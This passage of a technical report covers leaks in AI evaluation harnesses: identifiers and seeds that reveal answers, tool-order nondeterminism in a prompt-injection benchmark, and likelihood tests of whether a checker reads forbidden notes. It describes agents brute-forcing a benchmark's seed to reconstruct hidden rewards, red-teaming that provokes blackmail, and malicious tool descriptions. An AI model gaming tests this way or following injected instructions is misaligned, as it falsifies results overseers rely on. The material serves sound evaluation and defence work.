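$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

the share of the questions with that piece whose answer is $l$. If 40 codes contain "rev" and the answer to 35 of those questions is B, then "rev" gives the answer away. Rare pieces will often look lopsided by chance, so the count needs to be reasonably large.

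A high score does not prove that the checker used the identifiers. A checker that sees one question at a time can't learn that numbers 17 to 32 mean B unless it can also see other questions or saw the file in training. If the language model beats chance without any training, the problem is more urgent because the checker could make the same inference during an ordinary call.

#### The chance rate when answers are unbalanced

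The chance rate of 25% depends on the equal numbers of each letter. Suppose instead that A is correct for 160 questions, B for 100, C for 80 and D for 60. A guesser that always picks A scores 40% without knowing anything about the individual questions, so a score of 37% looks unremarkable. But if the classifier picks each letter equally often, it would still score only 25% by chance, and 37% is strong evidence of a leak. The rate to compare with is

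$$\sum_{l} \frac{g_l}{N} \cdot \frac{t_l}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $g_l$ is how often the guesser picked letter $l$, and $t_l$ is how often $l$ is the correct answer. The auditor can get the same figure by shuffling the answers among the questions several thousand times and scoring the same guesses each time. The shuffled scores also show how much luck varies.

Another solution is to report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each correct answer. With four options, always picking A scores 25%, however common A is. In Grynets and colleagues' data, 20 of every 26 records were faulty, so calling every record faulty was right 77% of the time but had a balanced accuracy of 50%.

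The auditor should also run the baseline to predict whether the solver was right. Token counts and finish reasons reveal little about the correct letter but may reveal much about the correct verdict. If the solver answers 300 of the 400 questions correctly, a guesser that always picks "right" scores 75% and would raise a false alarm if compared with 50%.

### Five checks for a judge and a probe

Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, list checks for metadata leaks in automated red-teaming. One model plays a user who tries to provoke a certain bad behaviour, such as blackmail, in the model under audit, and a judge model scores how strongly the audited model showed it. Jao and Lampinen also train a linear probe to predict, from the audited model's activations (its internal values), the scores the judge will give later in the conversation. The search uses these predictions to choose which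 conversations to continue.

The prompts in this system contain the name of the behaviour, an identifier for the starting scenario and the instructions to the model that plays the user. If these reach the judge, it may give a high score because the conversation is about blackmail, even if the audited model did nothing wrong. The probe learns from the judge's scores, so it picks up the same error. It can also learn to recognise a scenario from its text, since that text affects the activations throughout the conversation. Two of the five checks concern the judge and three the probe:

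| Check | Applies to | What the auditor does | Sign of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Judge | Strips or neutralises behaviour names, scenario identifiers and instructions in a sample of conversations, and has the judge score them again | The scores change a lot |
| Metadata-only | Judge | Gives the judge the system prompt and scenario without any of the audited model's replies | The scores are above the bottom of the scale |
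| Held-out seeds | Probe | Trains the probe on some scenarios ("seeds") and tests it on others | The probe does much worse on the new scenarios |
| Prefix-only | Probe | Trains a probe on activations from the scenario text, before the audited model has replied | The probe predicts the judge's scores better than chance |
| Permuted labels | Probe | Shuffles the behaviour labels among the scenarios and trains again | The probe still scores well |

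Jao and Lampinen say that an experiment has to pass these checks before they trust its scores. Their paper reports no results from the checks, so it gives no evidence of how often each one finds a problem.

The redaction check is also harder than it sounds. The judge's prompt, which the paper prints, states the behaviour under audit because the judge needs that information to score. Deleting every mention of the behaviour would change the scores even if there were no leak. It makes more sense to remove the behaviour's name and keep a description of what counts as that behaviour.

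An earlier experiment in the paper supports the concern about probes. Jao and Lampinen trained probes on pairs of conversations, one with the bad behaviour and one without, and produced the pairs in four ways. Probes from two of the methods had an AUROC of 0.94 on test pairs made the same way, but averaged 0.51 and 0.43 on pairs made in the other ways, where 0.5 is chance. They attribute the drop to shortcuts, in one case the writing style of the model that produced the contrasting replies and in the other the length of those replies. A probe can therefore do well on held-out data by detecting how the dataset was made rather than the behaviour.

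In the example, the redaction check can be applied directly to the checker. The harness reruns the 400 questions with identifiers and metadata removed, and the auditor compares the number of changed verdicts with the floor of 24. If the number is clearly higher, the removed fields affected the verdicts. Removing the fields in stages can then show which one mattered. *ArtifactLinker* (2026), which predicts evaluation links between scientific artifacts, masked its metadata in stages. For a language-model baseline, average precision, which measures how well it ranked true links above false ones, fell from 0.820 with dataset names masked to 0.738 with task types, identifying names and leaderboard phrases masked as well. The scores of the system's graph-based models hardly changed.

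No call in the example uses a probe, but the classifier in the metadata-only baseline needs similar safeguards. Training the classifier on four groups and testing it on the fifth, for each group in turn, serves the same purpose as held-out seeds. For the permuted-label check, the auditor shuffles the answers among the questions and retrains the classifier. It should then guess about 100 answers correctly. A score near 148 would mean that the test is faulty, for example because the same questions appear in both training and test groups.

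Shuffling also helps when the auditor tries many classifiers and reports the best one. The best of 20 will usually beat 25% by luck, and repeating the whole procedure on shuffled answers shows by how much.

### Random identifiers and lists of permitted fields

The simplest repair is to send the checker no identifier. Grynets and colleagues did this for their judges, and in their own records they replaced the old identifiers with a hash of the inputs the judge was allowed to see. The hash must exclude the reference answer. Otherwise, an agent with a Python tool could hash the question with each of the four answer letters and see which result matched the identifier.

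Some calls need an identifier, for example to name a file. The safest choice is a new random string that the harness generates for each run, with the table matching strings to questions kept where no call can read it. A hash of the question makes runs easier to compare because it never changes, but this also means a later run could use it to look up the question in a shared store. Attachments, run names and batch identifiers need the same treatment as question codes.

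For all other metadata, the harness should build each payload from an allow-list, a short list of the fields that the call may receive:

```python
CHECKER_FIELDS = ["question", "options"]

payload = {name: record[name] for name in CHECKER_FIELDS}
payload["public_answer"] = public_answer
```

A list of forbidden fields lets through any field that somebody adds later. Inspect, for instance, began keeping the response headers of model calls in October 2026, so a harness that relied on such a list written that summer would have started to forward them. An allow-list keeps a new field out until someone decides to include it.

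Grynets and colleagues also tested the boundary. They put a unique canary in every cell that held label information, and their software checked that none appeared in the requests, logs or outputs. They then rewrote all the labels and checked that requests and outputs stayed byte-identical. With a live model, only the requests can be expected to match exactly, because outputs can vary between runs. Three runs of GPT-4o at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness, disagreed on 6 of the 247 records.

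After the repair, the auditor reruns the metadata-only baseline on any metadata that still reaches the checker. If none does, the test is unnecessary. If the checker still needs a file name, now random, and the classifier guesses 104 of 400 answers correctly, its accuracy is 26%, well within one standard deviation of chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 30%, so a leak could still reveal up to about 28 answers. A script should therefore keep comparing every payload with the allow-list.

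Removing an identifier from a dataset does not remove the differences between the groups it marked. Perlich and colleagues suspected that the KDD Cup data would still leak without the patient numbers, because images from different sources might differ slightly, for instance in average brightness. They tried to predict a patient's number group from the 117 measurements, using only the healthy spots so that signs of disease could not reveal the group. The AUROC was 0.865 for the lowest numbers and 0.75 for the highest. They concluded that every entrant had probably benefited from the leak without knowing it.

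The same could happen to an evaluator who takes the wrong answers from a small model and then deletes the model names. If the small model writes shorter answers, the checker can still use length to tell right answers from wrong ones. The evaluator has to change the dataset by taking right and wrong answers from the same model and matching them for length.

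## Random seeds and the order of items

Evaluations use random numbers to shuffle answer options, pick questions and choose each word of a reply. A program's random-number generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If a seed depends on the target, it can reveal the answer. A seed unrelated to the target can still change the verdicts, for instance by changing the order in which a model sees its tools. These two faults need different tests and repairs.

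### Seeds that give away the answer

Suppose the harness in the example arranges the options of question number `i` with this function:

```python
def arrange(i, correct, wrong):
    random.seed(i)
    random.shuffle(wrong)
    wrong.insert(i % 4, correct)
    return wrong
```

The last step puts the correct option for question `i` at position `i % 4`, the remainder when `i` is divided by 4. Positions count from zero, so question 30, with remainder 2, has the answer C. Over 400 questions, each letter is correct exactly 100 times, as the programmer intended. But anyone who knows the rule and the question number, which is also the seed, can answer all 400 questions without reading them.

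The question number may reach the checker in its prompt, a file name or the command that started a program. If the harness is open source, the model may also know the rule from seeing the code in training.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent can gain from knowing the random seed. They built probes on two algorithm-design tasks from MLS-Bench. In one task, the agent writes a policy that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The harness passed its seed as a visible command-line setting. One agent wrote the seed, 42, into its code. Another tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round's data to within $10^{-12}$. Knowing the seed let the agent reconstruct the hidden rewards and choose the best option every round, which raised the score from about 0.4 to 1.0.

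In the other task, the agent has to work out which variables cause which. The data generator listed causes before their effects, so code that let only earlier variables influence later ones scored 0.639 instead of 0.018. Neither agent opened a forbidden file, so a log of file reads would look normal. Shao and colleagues constructed both cases, so the cases don't show how often ordinary agents exploit such patterns. In their audit of another benchmark, AutoLab, 24 of the 36 tasks had an exploitable weakness, and a predictable generator was the main weakness in only one.

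A seed can also depend on the answer in a less visible way. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a test of models that process video and sound, shuffles six options with a seed computed as a hash of the video's identifier, the correct answer and the shuffle number. The paper reports a check that the correct answer landed in each position about equally often (16.7%, give or take 1.2 points), but that check can't detect a link between the seed and the answer. Someone who had the seed, the identifier and the shuffle number could hash each candidate answer and see which one reproduces the seed. Nothing suggests that any model saw the seeds, but a harness doesn't need to include the answer in the hash.

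### Predicting the answer from the seed

The test for this fault is a version of the metadata-only baseline:

1. List every seed and item number that the harness uses for a question, next to the correct letter.
2. For each divisor from 2 to 20, compute the remainder of the seed. On half of the questions, find the most common correct letter for each remainder, and use it to guess the answers on the other half.
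3. Run the harness's own shuffling code with each seed and check whether the result predicts the correct letter.

With the `arrange` function, the remainder after dividing the question number by 4 predicts every answer correctly, compared with 25% by chance. The classifier in the previous section would also detect this pattern, because the last digit of the question number narrows the answer to two letters and so gets about half of them right. But if the questions had three options and the rule used `i % 3`, the last digit would not help predict the answer. The remainders therefore need their own test. The permuted-label check applies here too, because the auditor tries 19 divisors.

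Step 3 catches a fault that checking remainders would miss. Many datasets list the correct option first and rely on the harness to shuffle the options. If the harness uses the question number as the seed, the correct letters look random, but an agent with a Python tool can repeat the shuffle and find the letter of the correct option.

Comparing payloads built from the real answer key and a shifted one would also expose `arrange`, because a different key moves a different option to the chosen position. The comparison can't detect the same fault if the dataset's author arranged the options before publishing it.

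### Separate, private generators

The repair is to draw one long random seed, keep it where no call can read it, and derive a separate generator for each purpose:

```python
master = secrets.token_hex(32)
option_rng = random.Random(master + "/options")
question_rng = random.Random(master + "/questions")

letters = list("ABCD") * 100
option_rng.shuffle(letters)
```

The `secrets` module takes its numbers from the operating system's cryptographic source, and a seed of this length has far too many possible values for an agent to try them all. The list `letters` gives the position of the correct option for each question. Each letter is still correct 100 times, but the question number no longer predicts which letter is correct.

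Separate generators also keep runs comparable. When the whole program uses one generator, an extra random draw anywhere shifts every later draw. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a coding agent that fell back on a serial version of its program. The seed stayed the same, but each problem received different random numbers, so the new results were not comparable with the saved baseline. The agent had to restore a separate seed for each problem and rerun the candidate.

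*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering, uses a private seed to protect its hidden test cases. A published program generates these cases by redrawing the numbers in public ones, and the operator keeps only the seed secret. Anyone can inspect how the cases are generated without learning which ones are in use. The operator publishes only summary results, because an agent's solution to a hidden case would reveal the answer.

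### A benchmark that depends on Python's hash seed

A random seed can change the verdicts even if it contains no information about the target. Bounite and Iklassov traced such a case in Agent Security Bench (ASB), which tests whether attackers can manipulate language-model agents. Each of the 400 cases they used gives an agent, such as a financial analyst, two harmless tools and an attacker's tool whose description contains a malicious instruction. The attack succeeds if the attacker's goal appears in the transcript, which happens when the agent calls the attacker's tool.

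They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, twice on a server that they had configured to be deterministic. The task, the tools, the instruction and the model were the same, yet 59 of the 400 verdicts differed. The cause was one step in the harness:

1. The harness collects the names of the tools in a Python set, a structure without a defined order, and turns the set into a list.
2. The order of that list depends on the hashes of the names. Python randomises these hashes each time a program starts, to defend against an attack that slows programs down with colliding strings.
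3. The setting `PYTHONHASHSEED` fixes the hashes, but ASB leaves it unset. Each new run may therefore put the attacker's tool in a different place.
4. Some models favour the first tool in the list.

Bounite and Iklassov tested whether the seed affected the verdicts only through the tool order. Across seven open-weight agents, they made 20,770 comparisons of the same case under two seeds. In 5,439 of them, the two seeds happened to produce the same order, and no verdict changed. All 1,313 changed verdicts were among the other 15,331, where the order differed. A second benchmark, InjecAgent, has a fixed tool order, and a new seed changed none of its 397 verdicts.

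Most verdict changes between seeds do not show up in the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. Between two seeds, the agents changed 2.3% to 14.2% of their verdicts on average, but no agent's success rate moved by more than 5 percentage points because many changes cancelled out. Gemma-3-27B changed 7.0% of its verdicts between two seeds and had a success rate of 8.2% under both.

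Sorting the tool list makes its order the same every time, but it can also bias the results. In ASB, attacker tools have names like `DiagnosisManipulation`, which start with a capital, while harmless tools have lower-case names with underscores. Computers usually sort capitals before lower-case letters, so sorting puts the attacker's tool first and reverse sorting puts it last. With Llama-3.1-8B, 193 attacks succeeded in sorted order and 118 in reverse order. The sort order also changed a comparison between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart with reverse sorting, but Llama looked 12.6 points more vulnerable with normal sorting. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, and results for four of the seven agents changed by no more than 2.5 points.

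An auditor can look for the same fault by searching the harness code for sets, sorting commands and folder listings, then checking whether any of them determines the order in which a model sees items.

### Decision noninterference

Bounite and Iklassov call details such as the random seed and the order of items "content-free state". The term covers anything that a claim about the system doesn't mention and that carries no information about what is under test, including leftovers from earlier calls. This report calls these details incidental settings. Decision noninterference applies the earlier noninterference requirement to incidental settings instead of secrets. Each case's verdict must have the same distribution under every value that the evaluator has declared incidental.

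Whether a setting is incidental depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about an agent with a certain set of tools, the order of the tools is incidental. If an attacker can choose where its tool appears, the position is part of the claim, and the relevant figure for Llama-3.1-8B is the 48.2% success rate at the worst position. The evaluator has to decide which settings are incidental before the runs.

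### How large an effect has to be

When decision noninterference fails, an evaluator needs to know whether a reported effect is larger than the incidental settings could produce. Let $A$ be a defended agent and $B$ the same agent without the defence. Each runs twice, under different incidental settings, and a prime marks the second run. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the attack success rates, the measured effect of the defence is $\Delta = R_A - R_B$ the first time and $\Delta' = R_A' - R_B'$ the second. Bounite and Iklassov prove that

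$$|\Delta' - \Delta| \le I_A + I_B$$

where $I_A$ and $I_B$ are the influences of the change of settings on the two agents. The proof takes a few lines. Let $y_A(c)$ be agent $A$'s verdict on case $c$ from the set of cases $C$. A verdict is 0 or 1, so $|y_A'(c) - y_A(c)|$ equals 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. Therefore

$$|R_A' - R_A| \le \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} |y_A'(c) - y_A(c)| = I_A$$

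and the same holds for $B$. The change in $\Delta$ is the change in $R_A$ minus the change in $R_B$, so it can't exceed the sum of the two influences. It reaches the sum only if every changed verdict pushes $\Delta$ in the same direction.

Bounite and Iklassov use that sum as a margin. They run each system under two settings and attribute an effect to the defence only if it exceeds the margin both times. One of ASB's defences, the sandwich defence, repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points under one hash seed and by 1.8 points under another. The change of seed altered 59 verdicts of the undefended agent and 44 of the defended one, so the margin is

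$$\frac{59 + 44}{400} = 25.8 \text{ points}$$

and neither measured effect comes close. Of 18 combinations of agent and defence, five passed. The clearest was a warning around the task, which lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's rate by 26.2 and 25.1 points against a margin of 6.2.

The margin is strict because it assumes that every changed verdict works against the effect. On Qwen3-32B, the sandwich defence lowered the rate by 18.5 and 16.0 points and fell short of the 21.0-point margin, even though that agent's rate varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds. Sorting came close to the assumed worst case, since 84 of the 93 verdicts it changed moved in the same direction. In another respect the margin is too small, because three to six seeds revealed 1.5 to 2.3 times as many seed-dependent verdicts as two seeds did.

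The same arithmetic applies to the checker. Suppose a new prompt raises its correct verdicts from 280 to 300 out of 400, a gain of 5 points. Reordering the options changes 30 verdicts under the old prompt and 26 under the new one, so the margin is 14 points. Because the gain is smaller than the margin, option order could explain it. When the harness reorders the options, it also has to change the letters in the saved public answers and the reference answers, or the checker will judge different answers.

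### Why a pinned seed hides the problem

Evaluators often respond to unstable results by pinning the seed, which means setting it to a fixed value such as 0. With a pinned seed, Llama-3.1-8B returns the same 400 verdicts on every rerun on the same server. These reruns would make the result look completely stable, even though switching to another seed could still change 59 verdicts.

An evaluator who wants a defence to look good can try several seeds, pin the best one and publish a reproducible result. Evaluators should still record the seed so that others can repeat the run, but they should also run the evaluation with at least one other seed.

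### Ordering items with a key

Bounite and Iklassov remove the dependence on the hash seed with what they call a keyed order. It uses HMAC, a standard function that turns a text and a secret key into a number that looks random:

1. The evaluator draws one random key of 256 bits.
2. For each case, the harness applies HMAC to the case's identifier with that key, which gives the case its own key.
3. The harness writes each item, such as a tool's name and description, in one standard format.
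4. It applies HMAC to each item with the case's key, and sorts the items by the resulting numbers.

In Python this takes a few lines:

```python
def mac(key, text):
    return hmac.new(key, text.encode(), hashlib.sha256).digest()

def keyed_order(key, case_id, items):
    case_key = mac(key, case_id)
    return sorted(items, key=lambda item: mac(case_key, json.dumps(item, sort_keys=True)))
```

The order depends only on the evaluator's key, the case and the items' contents, so the items' original order and Python's hash seed no longer affect it. A naming habit also can't systematically put one kind of tool first. When the items are answer options, they must not include a field that marks the correct one, or the order would again depend on the answer.

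With the keyed order, changing the hash seed from 0 to 1 changed no verdict for any of the seven agents, whereas under ASB's original code it changed between 7 and 59 of 400. A different key still changes the order, and two keys disagreed on 13.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts, about as many as two hash seeds did under the original code. But the evaluator can draw keys deliberately and average over them, which can't be done with a hash seed that nobody recorded. Publishing a hash of the keys before the runs proves that nobody picked them afterwards.

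### Averaging over keys

Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate depends on the order in this way:

| Order of the tools | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reverse-sorted | 29.5% |
| ASB's own order, hash seed 0 | 36.2% |
| Keyed, average over 12 keys | 38.1% |
| Sorted | 48.2% |

The keyed average estimates the success rate when every position is equally likely. Its precision follows from the disagreement between runs. If case $c$ succeeds with probability $p_c$ under a random key, its verdict has variance $p_c(1-p_c)$, and two runs disagree on it with probability $2p_c(1-p_c)$, exactly twice as much. If the cases vary independently, the average over $K$ keys therefore has variance

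$$\frac{\bar{I}}{2|C|K}$$

where $\bar{I}$ is the expected share of verdicts on which two runs disagree. For Llama-3.1-8B, $\bar{I}$ is 0.136, so a single run over 400 cases has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and an average over eight keys has one of about 0.5.

The standard deviation across keys was 1.21 points, close to the predicted 1.31. Across hash seeds it was 2.09, compared with the predicted 1.33. A single hash seed determines the order of every set in the program, so the cases don't vary independently, and statistical tests that assume they do will understate the uncertainty.

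#### The randomization test

To decide whether a defence has an effect, Bounite and Iklassov compare averages with a test that makes no assumption about how the cases vary. With six keys for each version of the agent, it works like this:

1. Run the defended agent under six random keys and the undefended agent under six others, and compute the difference between the two average success rates.
2. Assume that the defence does nothing. The 12 results are then 12 draws from the same system, and the labels "defended" and "undefended" are arbitrary.
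3. Reassign the labels in every possible way, six to each group. There are $\binom{12}{6} = 924$ ways. Compute the difference for each.
4. The p-value is the share of the 924 differences that are at least as large as the observed one, ignoring the sign.

If all six defended runs have lower rates than all six undefended runs, only two of the 924 possible assignments give so large a difference, the actual one and the one with the groups swapped. The p-value is then 2/924, or about 0.002. With four keys per group there are 70 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.029, which makes it hard to correct for testing several defences at once.

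False defences were planted in keyed runs of Llama-3.1-8B to measure how well the test detects real effects. Each one made a random set of cases fail in every run of one group. The test found an effect of 3 points in all 2,000 trials. McNemar's test, a standard comparison of paired verdicts, found it in only 29.5% of trials with one run per group.

Small effects are easier to detect when both versions run under the same keys, because otherwise one version may happen to get keys that give higher scores. Undefended Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.6 points higher under its first six keys than under the next six. With matched keys, the test flips the signs of the per-key differences between the two versions. Bounite and Iklassov specified such a test in advance for the sandwich defence, using eight new keys. The defence lowered the success rate under all eight, by 4.8 points on average (p = 0.016 after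 correction for two comparisons).

The sandwich defence therefore has a small but real effect on Llama-3.1-8B that the margin test could not attribute to the defence. The randomization test suits an evaluator who draws the keys, while the margin test is better for results whose settings someone else may have chosen. Running eight keys for each version requires 16 full runs, which took between 8 and 38 hours of GPU time on the hardware used.

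### When order changes a judge's decision

The order of evidence can matter as well as the order of tool lists. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven language-model judges 98 proposed actions, such as a change to a customer's account, and asked them to allow the action, block it or ask the user. They showed the same evidence for each action in several orders. Six of the judges changed their decisions with the order on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 7%. Showing the evidence again in the same order changed at most 4 in 97 decisions.

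One remedy is to show the judge the evidence in three keyed orders and accept a decision only if all three agree. In one study, this reduced contradictions between two independent evaluations of the same action from 3–47% to 0–2%, but the judges then gave no decision on 5–65% of the actions. That is reasonable for a system that can pass unclear cases to a person. For a measurement such as the checker's, averaging over orders is better, because dropping the questions on which the verdicts disagree would leave out the hardest ones.

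The order of answer options has a similar effect. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, ran its multiple-choice questions once in their original order and twice with the options shuffled. Shuffling generally hurt smaller models more, but it also affected frontier models. On one small dataset, reordering the options changed Grok 4's score more than repeating the run in the same order did. In *Senses Wide Shut*, shuffling changed accuracy on the misleading questions by at most 2 points for five of eight open models, but Qwen3-Omni lost 11.2 points.

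### What an API's seed setting guarantees

Some providers accept a seed with each request, which controls how the model samples its words. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* promises only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed. It marks as deprecated both the seed setting and `system_fingerprint`, a field meant to reveal changes on OpenAI's servers. The newer Responses API has no seed setting, as a developer complained on OpenAI's forum in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*. Microsoft warns Azure users that replies still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match, and that longer replies vary more.

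LangChain, a toolkit for building on language models, also describes the seed for Google's models as best effort. Cohere promises the same tokens for the same seed, but warns that a model update may invalidate it.

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word, doesn't guarantee identical replies either. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, identical inputs can still produce different outputs, including with Claude models on other companies' clouds. Some models no longer allow the setting. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject the setting too, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

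### Why identical requests get different replies

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A language model does billions of such additions for each token it writes.

A provider's server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. A different order slightly shifts the model's score for each possible next token. The computation may be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a user doesn't control which batch a request lands in. The shift usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are nearly tied, the model may choose the other one, and the rest of the reply then builds on a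 different token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found this pattern in thousands of replies from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds, where divergences were rare and concentrated at a small number of token positions.

In 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified varying batch sizes as the main reason identical requests can get different replies. A forum post titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* summarises their experiment, in which 1,000 identical requests to ordinary server software produced 80 different replies. After they rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 replies were the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a server program that evaluators can use to run open-weight models themselves.

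Identical requests can get different replies for reasons other than batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, which rules out batching with other requests, and found that replies could still differ depending on whether the server reused cached work for the start of the prompt. Storing the model's weights at lower precision made this worse. Successive requests to a commercial API may also run on different machines (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Bounite and Iklassov found that even two copies of their deterministic server, started with identical settings, could differ on 116 of 397 verdicts. They therefore compared runs within one copy, or checked first that two copies gave identical results.

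These differences make up the floor, and they can hide the effect of an incidental setting. On ASB, Bounite and Iklassov could not separate the influence of the hash seed from the floors of 13.8% and 8.1% they measured for the two Gemini models. The seed's effect was still detectable on their own server with batching switched on, where a plain rerun changed 1.4–6.3% of the verdicts of four agents and a new seed changed 6.7–15.1%.

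The floor also depends on the task. In a third benchmark, AgentDojo, the hash seed can change the prompts of 35 cases. On those cases, rerunning changed no outcomes for either Gemini model but changed 10 for K2-Horizon-375B, an open-weight model. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three commercial services on function-calling tasks and found that only 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of items ever changed across reruns. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a floor measured on someone else's benchmark applies to their own. A low floor also doesn't mean that a score is stable, because rewording the prompts without changing their meaning moved the results 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning them.

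## Testing influence by replacing the forbidden input

Each test so far looks for information on one particular route. In the next test, the harness instead replaces the forbidden content while keeping the permitted inputs fixed, and the auditor compares the effect on the output with the floor.

In the example, the harness replaces the solver's private notes with other notes everywhere it stores them, including the conversation history, the working folder and the objects it passes between steps. It then sends the checker the saved public answer as usual. An evaluator who can read the model's token probabilities can measure the effect on a single reply. If the API returns only text, the evaluator has to compare verdicts over many questions.

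### The counterfactual likelihood test

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so it can also score a reply that already exists. Lorup uses this to test for influence. Let $X$ be the private text, $P$ the public text that follows it, and $T$ the later role's reply. The test takes a donor $X'$, a private text from another sample, and builds two contexts:

$$C_{\text{nat}} = [\text{context}, X, P] \qquad C_{\text{cf}} = [\text{context}, X', P]$$

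For each context $C$, it computes the average negative log-likelihood of the reply,

$$\ell(C,T) = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{|T|} \log p(t_i \mid C, t_{<i})$$

where $|T|$ is the number of tokens in the reply, $t_i$ is the $i$-th token and $t_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. A low value means that the reply was likely in that context. The result of the test is the shift

$$\Delta = \ell(C_{\text{cf}},T) - \ell(C_{\text{nat}},T)$$

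A positive shift means the reply fits the real private text better than it fits the donor. The unit is nats per token because the logarithms are natural.

Suppose the solver and the checker are two roles in one conversation with an open-weight model, and the evaluator has merely told the checker to ignore the solver's notes. On the cobalt-60 question, one replacement works like this:

1. The solver's notes contain "3 × 5.27 = 15.8 years", the public answer is "C", and the checker has replied "Right", with a short justification that mentions 15.8 years.
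2. The auditor picks the notes from a question about the boiling point of ethanol, which have the same number of tokens, and puts them in place of the real notes. The question, the public answer and the checker's reply stay as they were.
3. The model scores the checker's 20-token reply after the real notes. The log-probabilities add up to −6.0, so $\ell = 0.30$.
4. It scores the same reply after the ethanol notes. The sum is −8.4, so $\ell = 0.42$.
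5. The shift is 0.12 nats per token. Over the whole reply that is 2.4 nats, so the reply is about $e^{2.4} \approx 11$ times less likely after the ethanol notes.

The notes therefore affect what the checker writes, despite the instruction. We can't tell from the shift whether the real notes helped the checker or the ethanol notes distracted it, but neither could happen if the checker had no access to the notes.

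The test is closely related to noninterference. If the model sampled the reply under the real notes at temperature 1, the expected value of the total shift $|T|\Delta$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of replies, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero only if the distributions are the same. Take the earlier case of a checker that returns "right" 50% of the time under one forbidden input and 60% under another, where counting changed verdicts shows no excess over the floor. For a reply consisting of only the verdict, the expected shift is

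$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.02$$

which is small but not zero.

To run the test, the evaluator needs the probability of each token in a fixed text. vLLM, an open-source program for running open-weight models, returns these through its `prompt_logprobs` setting if the evaluator appends the reply to the prompt. If the verdict is a single token at the start of the reply, `logprob_token_ids` is simpler, because it returns the probabilities of chosen tokens such as "right" and "wrong". Commercial interfaces may offer neither. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets developers call Claude through OpenAI's software ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty. It doesn't return an error, so a harness might record the empty field as a result.

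### Why shared words and canaries fail

Lorup's study, from May 2026, compared this test with simpler ones on two versions of the proposer-and-verifier model. In one, the verifier could read the proposer's private text. In the other, the mask blocked it. A useful measure should give a much higher figure for the first version:

| Measure | Private text visible to the verifier | Private text masked |
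|---|---|---|
| Shared four-item sequences | not measured | 84% |
| Shared sequences, leaving out those already in the prompt or public messages | 64% | 54% |
| Verifier repeats a planted canary | 0% | 0% |
| Likelihood shift | 54.4% | 13.6% |

Most of the 84% was text the two roles had produced separately. Excluding text the verifier could have copied from a permitted source lowered the figure to 54%. However, the version with full access scored only 10 points higher, too small a gap for an auditor to tell which version was in use.

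Canaries produced false negatives instead. Lorup inserted random strings or absurd claims into the private text, and the verifier never repeated them, even when it could read them. Models trained to follow instructions often leave out irrelevant nonsense. This problem affects only canaries that the model has to repeat, not those that the auditor searches for in a payload log.

Similar failures have occurred in security software. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff, that put a canary in front of an application's system instructions and raise an alarm if it appears in a reply. They ran 11,000 attack prompts of 11 types, all selected because they had made a GPT-3.5 application reveal its instructions. With the default settings, the canary checks caught at most about 1% of any type, because the model usually repeated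 the instructions without the canary. They then added a line to Rebuff's version telling the model that the canary was a secret to include only when somebody asked for its instructions. With that line, the check caught 41% to 94% of the attacks, depending on the type.

When an auditor asks a model directly about earlier text, the wording of the question affects the result. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits methods for keeping the examples in a prompt private, uses a language model to rewrite its question so that it detects the canary more accurately. Before relying on a checker's denial in the recall test, an auditor should try several wordings on a payload that contains the canary.

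The likelihood test separated the two versions because it doesn't require the verifier to repeat anything. The average shift was 0.068 nats per token with the private text visible and 0.022 with it masked. Lorup first defines the influence rate as the share of tests with any positive shift. By that definition, shifts equally likely to be positive or negative would give a rate of 50%, so 54.4% would be weak evidence of access. But the larger study counts only shifts above 0.05 nats, and the earlier figures seem to use a similar threshold. One of them combines a rate of 2.0% with an average shift of +0.011. Without a threshold, the few positive shifts would have to average more than 0.5 nats per token to produce that result. An auditor should choose the threshold before the runs and report it with the rate.

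### When the donor has a different length

Lorup's first version of the test allowed donors of any length, which created a false signal. The model encodes positions with RoPE, so the attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them. A longer donor pushes the public message and the reply further from the question, which can change their likelihood even if the verifier can't read any of the donor.

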